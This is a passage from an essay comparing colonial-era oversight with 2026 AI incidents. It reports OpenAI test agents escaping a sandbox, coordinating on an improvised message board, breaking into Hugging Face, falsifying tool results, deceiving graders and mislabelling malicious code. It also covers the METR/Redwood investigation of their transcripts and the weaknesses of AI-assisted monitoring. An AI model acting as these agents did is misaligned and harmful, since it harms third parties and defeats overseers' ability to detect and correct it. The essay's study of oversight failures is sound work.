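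The directors could not have stopped the war by reading faster. Steamers and the land route through Egypt had cut the mail from Bombay to about six weeks, so London could have learned of Miani around the end of March. An order to withdraw would have reached India around the middle of May, well after the second battle. London might have heard of the demands on the amirs before the fighting, since they dated from late 1842. But the Secret Committee handled papers on war and diplomacy, so 21 of the 24 directors had to wait to see them.

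After seeing the papers, the directors condemned the treatment of the amirs as unjust and impolitic. Sir Robert Peel's cabinet also disliked the annexation. William Gladstone, who had just joined the cabinet, recalled decades later that ministers thought giving Sind up would do more harm than keeping it. Napier remained governor of Sind until 1847.

In April 1844 the directors voted unanimously to recall Ellenborough, against the cabinet's wishes. Their grievances included Sind, the short war he had fought in Gwalior and his barely hidden contempt for them. The government made him an earl and sent his brother-in-law, Sir Henry Hardinge, to replace him. The directors had read the record, reached a judgment and punished the man responsible, going further than Hicks Beach's cabinet did with Frere in 1879, but the amirs did not get Sind back.

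Mill, who handled much of the correspondence about the Indian states, may have had Sind in mind when he spoke to the Lords eight years later. He told them that London could set aside "very few acts of the Government of India" after the event. In an emergency such as war, the Governor-General had to make the decision, and the authorities in London could only give an opinion afterwards.

### What the record did achieve

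The system worked best on acts that London could reverse. Mill wrote that London could stop financial corruption, cancel improper appointments, control salaries and correct injustices to individuals. London could still cancel a bad appointment with a reply that arrived a year later.

The written record also gave London influence over slow decisions. Mill drafted about seventeen dispatches on education between 1825 and 1836, and Moir thinks real consultation was possible on subjects like this. Governors came and went, but the well-indexed files stayed at East India House, where Mill worked for 35 years. He claimed officers in India almost always knew from earlier correspondence whether London was likely to approve a plan. If so, past reviews affected decisions the directors had not yet heard about, and the delay mattered less.

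The argument between the two London bodies was partly real. Mill remembered that several directors were ready to go to prison rather than sign an order they thought grossly unjust, and they won. He also said that the Board changed the substance of fewer than one draft in a hundred, but Moir's spot checks suggest that it altered most of Mill's political drafts at the unofficial stage, if only slightly. Mill admitted that the Chairmen seldom sent up a draft they knew the President would reject. Moir concludes that the men who wrote the dispatches reviewed policy in India more often than they controlled it.

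It is harder to establish whether officers behaved more cautiously because they expected examiners to read their papers. That is a reasonable guess for an official who hoped for promotion and was spending public money, but less convincing for a Governor-General with an army. Ellenborough knew the system from the inside and still annexed Sind. His recall did not stop his successors from annexing the Punjab in 1849 and Oudh in 1856, though the directors had consented to the annexation of Oudh beforehand.

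## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: recorded warnings that did not reach decision-makers

The East India Company's directors waited about six weeks for news of a battle in Sind. OpenAI faced no such delay in 2026, because its agents ran on its own computers and it stored records of what they did. In late May some of its staff saw agents breaking the rules of a closed research environment. In July agents escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

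OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Like Frere's dispatches, it was written by the party whose conduct is in question, and it is the source of most public information about the early warnings. OpenAI also let two outside research groups investigate, but according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, by which time the warnings had already failed to reach decision-makers.

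### The test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the internet. It had switched off the safety filters that its public products use, to measure what the models could do without them. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, did some. Agents in the sandbox could reach one shared service inside the company, Artifactory, which stores software packages.

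Part of the test may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. These make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join these discussions.

### Who knew what, from May to July

The discussions began before the attack and outside ExploitGym. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory, the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May agents were also using it to reach the internet. OpenAI writes that around then "an internal team" saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does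 not identify the team or explain what the team did with this information.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The responders seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before.

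Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took Artifactory down. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the login the agents had shared and brought a rebuilt version online within hours. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. But the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time", and the tests resumed on 7 July.

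Minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a new route. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attacker had accessed any OpenAI data.

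On 19 July the monitoring tool raised a third alert, about unusual requests involving Artifactory accounts. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company treats as a separate episode from the attack on Hugging Face. While cleaning up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the passwords during its own response, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. Each company had held part of the relevant information for days, and OpenAI might have taken even longer to share its part if its agents had not also attacked OpenAI.

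### The delays and the speed of the attack

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before the attack began (11 July) | Days until OpenAI made the connection (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | 12 May | 60 | 69 |
| A team at OpenAI sees the messages and the internet access | about 26 May | 46 | 55 |
| Alert; responders identify the message board | 27 June | 14 | 23 |
| Alert after the outage | 5 July | 6 | 15 |
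| Tests resume | 7 July | 4 | 13 |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 0 | 9 |

Hicks Beach's department received Frere's ultimatum 22 days after the envoys had read it out, because the papers had to cross an ocean. OpenAI took 23 days after the June alert to make the connection with Hugging Face, even though it had no such transit delay.

The days before the attack matter more to a principal who wants to prevent harm. Staff noticed the agents' behaviour three times, between six and 46 days before the attack. The record therefore arrived early enough to act on, which the colonial ministers' records rarely did.

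The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even a manager who received a complete and honest summary every morning could have missed the whole escalation between one summary and the next. OpenAI took another nine days to recognise the agents as its own.

OpenAI responded much faster on 19 July, but still slowly by this measure. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. One agent also solved the problem the test had assigned it, three minutes before the responders stepped in.

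An earlier decision might not have protected Hugging Face. In July the agents used a different weakness from the one OpenAI had repaired, so stopping a single run on 27 June would not have closed it. Stopping all such tests until somebody understood the message board might have protected the company. The weeks of inaction may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI had trained the July agents while the first board and its route to the internet were open, and it found that training had rewarded agents for making contact through improvised channels. It thinks this probably made them more likely to come up with the idea of a message board.

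### Did anyone read the transcripts?

Nobody seems to have routinely read what the agents wrote. OpenAI had AI systems that checked agents' chains of thought, but it concedes that it used them mainly on agents that write code for its staff, and less on research runs. A network scan, an outage and some odd account requests set off the alerts in June and July, and none of these required anyone to read the agents' writing.

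Reading the transcripts before the attack would have been useful. When OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs afterward, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training and were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's automatic graders. Some had tried to tamper with their own logs, but OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the copies available to its monitors.

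Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed would have caught the behaviour and paged the security team more than a day before the attack. But by then on-call staff had known about the first message board for nearly two weeks. They had received an adequate alert about it and decided to let the run continue. OpenAI understood so little of what its agents were planning because transcripts went unread, but that doesn't explain why staff let the run continue.

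### The advice of 27 June

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which makes it hard to tell a careless judgment from a reasonable one that went wrong.

A likely reason is that ExploitGym tests whether agents can attack software, so a responder who traced a suspicious scan to it may have felt that he had explained the scan. The timing may also have contributed, since 27 June was a Saturday and the alert of 5 July came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, when senior people are harder to reach. This is guesswork, as OpenAI does not discuss staffing.

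The July responders had far more evidence, including proof that agents had taken over a company server. They treated the takeover as a break-in through faulty software, so they fixed the fault, told the developer and restarted the tests. The fix closed the route the agents had used, but the agents still had the same unsolvable tasks and the same inclination to look for help, and the new board appeared a day after the tests resumed. A responder who had read some of the messages as well as the server's settings might have predicted this.

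### How far up the warnings went

Responders identified the message board on 27 June. OpenAI admits that more than a week later, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. This is the best evidence that knowledge stayed at a low level of the company. OpenAI does not say whether the June responders had heard about the sighting in May. If they hadn't, they had no way to know that the behaviour was at least a month old.

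OpenAI's planned reforms support this explanation. The company intends to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who has the right to pause a test. It explains that agents' behaviour does not always fit the existing categories of safety and security incident. An employee who saw agents passing notes in June or July may therefore have had no obvious person to tell.

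The advice of 27 June resembles the "Put by?" that a Colonial Office clerk wrote on Governor Douglas's apology in 1857. In both cases a subordinate thought the matter needed no further action, and superiors may never have seen it. A responder who considers a finding minor has no reason to report it to superiors, so one bad judgment that Saturday could also explain much of the silence that followed. OpenAI has not published any record of who handled the June alert.

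One warning did reach top executives, however. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed them months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but it relies on unnamed employees for its report that OpenAI then added no new security measures. A longer copy of the article, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, adds that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes all such concerns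 seriously and has internal channels for them.

The emails were about weak monitoring in general, and executives could not have learned from them about a message board that did not yet exist or that nobody had reported to them. But if the newspaper's account is right, the leaders were partly responsible for their own ignorance in July, because they had heard that they could not see their tests clearly and had chosen to keep to the schedule. Hicks Beach had a better excuse for his ignorance, since there was no cable to Natal.

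### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI defends itself partly by pointing to the unusual setting. The models ran without the safeguards that customers get, and OpenAI found in later tests that its production instructions and software can cut the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also argues that the warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, but concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

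The reduced safeguards explain why the agents behaved as they did, but they are a poor excuse for not watching the agents, because a company that removes an agent's usual restraints has more reason to monitor it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, makes a similar argument. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet tested these allegations.

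OpenAI can fairly argue that the warning in May was clear only in hindsight, because one team had seen something odd and nobody had yet been harmed. That defence is weaker for 27 June, because the responders accurately described the message board and its use that day. By 5 July they also knew that agents had taken over a server. They could not have known that Hugging Face would be next, but they knew enough to keep the tests closed for longer than two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* fairly describes OpenAI as having "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

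Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, refers to prevention, whereas OpenAI referred to an "earlier response". The article's summary says the company saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run, which merges the May sighting with advice that on-call staff gave a month later. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. By OpenAI's account, its own alert of 19 July began the investigation and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face first, although it needed Hugging Face's answer to be sure. A Washington Post article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* opens by saying that staff "didn't notice for weeks", but at least one team noticed about two weeks after the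 first message, which is fairly fast given that OpenAI was not looking.

### What has come out since September

On 25 September researchers at Parse, a start-up, published a technical reconstruction. According to the AI Incident Database, they found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. OpenAI said this was consistent with activity it was already investigating. The number suggests how much material an investigator had to sift through, but it does not show who at OpenAI knew what in June.

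Soon afterwards, in early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Two of them had worked on the investigation and might know more about it. One of those two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that a manager or official on his exit call had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this, and outsiders can't judge who is right. The three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI has reason to care whether its staff feel that effect, because it relies on them to report worrying behaviour.

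David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned and criticised the company in an essay for The Atlantic. He thinks OpenAI fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI's handling of Artifactory fits this description, since it repaired the server after it broke and did not look into the agents' messages until after the attack.

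California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes the most substantial new claims. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports from the filing that OpenAI had made only 27 cases public by then. The cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

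The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. In August OpenAI had written that staff who could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes were expected to pause the activity.

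## The METR and Redwood investigation: reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the transcripts that had gone largely unread before the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined them as a contractor. Their investigation is a good test of whether people can use a nearly complete record, because the researchers had the agents' commands, results and raw reasoning, and knew enough about AI agents to understand this material.

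### What OpenAI gave them

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised in Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. The message board copy contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files, and once reassembled they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

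OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries available | Limit on AI analysis (tokens a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
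| 29–31 July | about 80, later 285 | about 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The original plan covered only the first visit. OpenAI delivered the full copy of the message board late on the last day of that visit, so under the plan the investigators would have had a few hours to look at it.

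### How long the reading would take

OpenAI removed some exact quantities from the published report, but the investigators write that the transcripts were often "many millions of tokens" long. If the average was 2 million, which may be too low, an average transcript would be 1.5 million words and take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or 65 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

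Cotra said the team stayed at the office until ten each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If all three worked twelve hours a day for six days, they had 216 hours between them, enough to read two transcripts. About 63,000 of the message board's entries were messages rather than files, and reading them at ten seconds each would have taken 175 of those hours.

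An AI system can process the same text far faster than a person. At the final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, one pass through all 2.6 billion tokens takes six and a half minutes, down from 65 minutes at the limit OpenAI first set. The investigators ran twelve searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. They used about $300 in credits per transcript, whereas paying a person $50 an hour to read one transcript once would cost $5,000.

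A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so each search went through the transcripts a stretch at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the entries in each stretch that seemed to show the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a sample of the rest, looked at parts of some transcripts and wrote a report for the investigators. Greenblatt told The Indian Express that no single AI could read all the data, so each might form a wrong impression and pass it on.

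### Did they have the whole record?

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This was reasonable, but it meant that the company under investigation had chosen the evidence, just as a governor chose what to enclose with a dispatch. The investigators therefore needed a way to measure what was missing from the selection.

The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the collection was complete, it should have contained a transcript for every message. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI looked harder and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of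 the relevant activity. The investigators had written two drafts of their report by then.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to choose transcripts. It supplied every transcript that mentioned the message board from ExploitGym runs by the two models involved between 7 and 13 July, nearly 1,200 in all. This time an AI agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, found a likely author for six more, and failed on one. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so the investigators may have counted a case twice.) Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the transcripts include a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

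With 93 exact matches in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 86 and 97 per cent. The jump from about a third to nine-tenths is still too large to be chance, and it is the strongest evidence that the final report describes the main events.

The test worked because there were two records of the same events, so the investigators could find gaps in one by comparing it with the other. The Colonial Office's lists of dispatches served the same purpose. The test would not reveal a missing agent that had never written on the main board, because that agent would leave no unmatched message. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised messages through Artifactory. The investigators also found agents swapping files through outside services, but they think this was a small part of the traffic.

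### What the transcripts revealed

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

The transcripts changed the accepted explanation of the attack. They showed that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Earlier coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the goal as stealing test solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to work out the answers. They didn't use it because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would read their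 transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. OpenAI had never set up this check.

The number of agents on the board is better established than their motives, because it comes from a simple text search, while an AI agent classified the motives. It examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and judged that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

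They also found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. They searched for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because other agents told them the results would help the group.

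To understand this, a reader had to know which agent wrote a message, which agents read it and what they did next. The investigators could not link messages to their readers across the whole attack until their third visit. Before that, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, meant a stage of some project. It was an agent's name, and it usually referred to an agent that handed out about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. Three experts had worked on the material, on and off, for more than two weeks before they could read it properly.

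### What the delegation cost

The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. Their own AI agents, which they call "analysis agents", usually chose the passages, though the investigators picked some at random and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. Most of what the investigators know about the incident comes from the analysis agents.

The analysis agents' summaries were meant to save the investigators from reading the transcripts, but they ran to well over a thousand pages. At 400 words a page, which is a guess, one person would need about 27 hours to read them once. The investigators write that they had no time to read or use much of the analysis from the final versions of three of the twelve searches, which covered joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks.

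Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart it drafted, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that turned out to be unfounded when the investigators checked them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who wrote in August that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

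The results also depended on how the investigators phrased the question. One search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted other ways of cheating the scorer, were around 50 per cent. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell how much it depended on the definition.

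The analysis agents also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". A transcript is full of the agent's reasons for what it did, and an AI summariser can accept these along with the facts. The investigators worry that their anecdotes make the agents look more honest and more impressive than they were.

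### The misdescribed code submission

In one example from the report, an agent used stolen credentials during the attack to submit a draft change to a private code repository at Hugging Face. The change was malicious, but the agent labelled it as temporary network diagnostics and added a note asking people not to merge it. A Hugging Face engineer who glanced at the list of proposed changes would have seen what looked like a colleague's routine test.

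An analysis agent read the transcript and wrote up the episode for the investigators. Its account did not clearly explain that the submission was malicious and that the submission's description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call the account substantially misleading, although they did not catch the agent in a direct lie.

They then asked another analysis agent to review the case. It suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than it was, because the agent under investigation had received approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. But "the board" was the message board, so the approval came from other agents involved in the same attack. And an agent that had to use stolen credentials had little reason to think the owner agreed.

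A manager who had asked for a summary and then a second opinion would have ended up further from the truth. The second opinion did not help because it came from the same kind of reader with the same weakness. The Colonial Office made a comparable mistake when it sent complaints about a governor to the governor for his comments. The stolen credentials, the malicious change and the innocent-sounding label were all in the transcript, and a competent person who read those few entries would have understood them.

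### Could the analysis agents have lied?

About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model summarising the conspiracy had also taken part in it and was not a neutral reader. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but write that they are "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". They add that reading about agents working together might have made Sol more likely to cover for them.

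Greenblatt half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation". The investigators have no evidence of sabotage, and carelessness and credulity are enough to explain the known errors. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks he probably will with future models.

Albergotti (2026) goes further in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*. He treats the investigation as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and thinks the idea "came up short". That seems too harsh on this evidence. Without AI, the three investigators could have read only two transcripts and would not have discovered how 1,200 agents had organised themselves. In their own defence, they write that a similar investigation by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

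The investigators also concede that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of the analysis agents' errors. Better instructions reduced some of the problems but did not remove them. The investigators are therefore less sure that they understand this incident than they would be with a simpler one that people could investigate by hand.

The AI sometimes did very well on work that the investigators could check against known facts, although nobody can check a summary of an agent's motives that way. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. An analysis agent helped to estimate the missing times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators then hid known times, one by one, and compared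 them with the estimates. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the tests came disproportionately from stretches with many clock readings.

### Gaps and false entries

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container, the isolated software environment it worked in. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. The investigators estimated that resets erased the record of 3 or 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they had found the board. Two of the 100 messages in the final tracing test came from such a gap. The same agent had written both, and it later noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages from itself that it did not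 remember sending. Some other transcripts ended too early, one possibly by more than three hours.

OpenAI collected its copy of the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had enough control over Artifactory to change or delete messages fairly easily. The investigators found agents that tried to delete messages but none that succeeded, and they think it unlikely that anyone seriously altered the board. However, they had no transcripts from after 13 July, so they could not check the days when the agents had the most control.

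Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, so that a recorded tool call or result differed from what happened. In every case the investigators found, an agent was trying out a method on a small scale, and the false entry was obvious to anyone who looked at it. They found no transcript in which an agent had used false entries to hide something important, but they can't rule it out, because a more careful forgery would be harder to find.

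The investigators nearly missed these cases. Their search for deception on an earlier visit did not find the false entries. After coming across examples during follow-up work, they wrote a search specifically for false entries, which found the 96 on the third visit. That search still missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so the true number is probably higher.

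The agents had interfered with the tool results, the part of a log that an agent isn't supposed to be able to write, so these entries were already false when OpenAI stored them. Safe storage protects entries only from later changes. No one has found evidence that the agents edited a transcript after it was stored, so OpenAI's report that no tampering changed its monitors' copies may be accurate in that sense.

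Oddly, the chain of thought was the more reliable part of the record here. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer would not look at it, and a search for attempts to disguise it found none. They discussed the false entries openly and expressed excitement when one worked. The preparations they had to make also remained visible in the transcript. All this made the forgeries easier to detect. However, the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and showed very little interest in fooling people. An agent that expected a human investigator might have been more careful about its reasoning as well.

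### A model that nobody could question

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The investigators could read what those agents had written but could not run the model again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out a partial replay to see how often the model would make the same choices again.

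METR had published its idea of a proper investigation just before the first visit. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. It thought this could take weeks or months. Wijk and his colleagues got the transcripts and the interviews, but not the main model or the training data. They could establish what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but not whether an agent would have joined the attack without pressure from the others, or how far it might have gone in a different situation.

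### The terms of access

These two questions were outside the agreement with OpenAI in any case. It listed seven questions about which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they collaborated or hid what they did. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The period covered formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the causes of the behaviour in training, any wider pattern of similar incidents, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the matter. So the outsiders who had read the agents' messages could not examine why OpenAI's staff had failed to act on them.

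OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, they could describe the terms of their access and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the text didn't disclose. They said it had not. METR had less freedom to disclose such things a year earlier, when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for a different model. A nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval, according to a note on METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025).

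The logs had to stay in OpenAI's offices, and the investigators did much of their writing elsewhere, without access to the transcripts. While off site, they added an anecdote about an agent that seems to agree to sacrifice its own run for the group. The AI-written analysis did not make clear whether the agent had gone through with it. Like the colonial ministers, the investigators had to rely on a report they could not check, so they published the anecdote with a footnote about the doubt.

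Critics mostly objected to the investigation's narrow scope. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected intellectual property as a reason to limit outside access. She pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

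OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report, and that the collaboration set an important precedent. The investigators broadly agree, describing the company's staff as forthcoming and noting that OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them broader data when they pointed out gaps. A company that only wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit, when the evidence was still too limited for confident conclusions.

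The investigators also acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They stand by their claims but say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during the drafting and redaction. This weakens the report, though probably more in its tone and emphasis than in its main findings, since it contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. The agreement also kept them from investigating some things at all, which is a larger loss.

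In November 2026 OpenAI announced longer assessments by the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. At the reading speed assumed above, one person working full time for four months could read almost seven transcripts.

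## Anthropic's search of 141,006 recorded test runs

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched stored transcripts of its tests and in two days found three sets of break-ins that its models had committed without its knowledge, the earliest in April. It could search the transcripts for something nobody had looked for at the time, whereas a colonial minister could not find in old dispatches what the governor had left out. Anthropic searched only after another company's agents had made the news.

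### The two-day search

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude, too, had reached the internet from a sealed environment. It began on Thursday 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By Friday it had identified all three incidents. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online. One person spending five hours on each transcript would have needed about 350 years to read them all.

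In September Anthropic said it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI did most of the searching, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, worked with Anthropic on the review.

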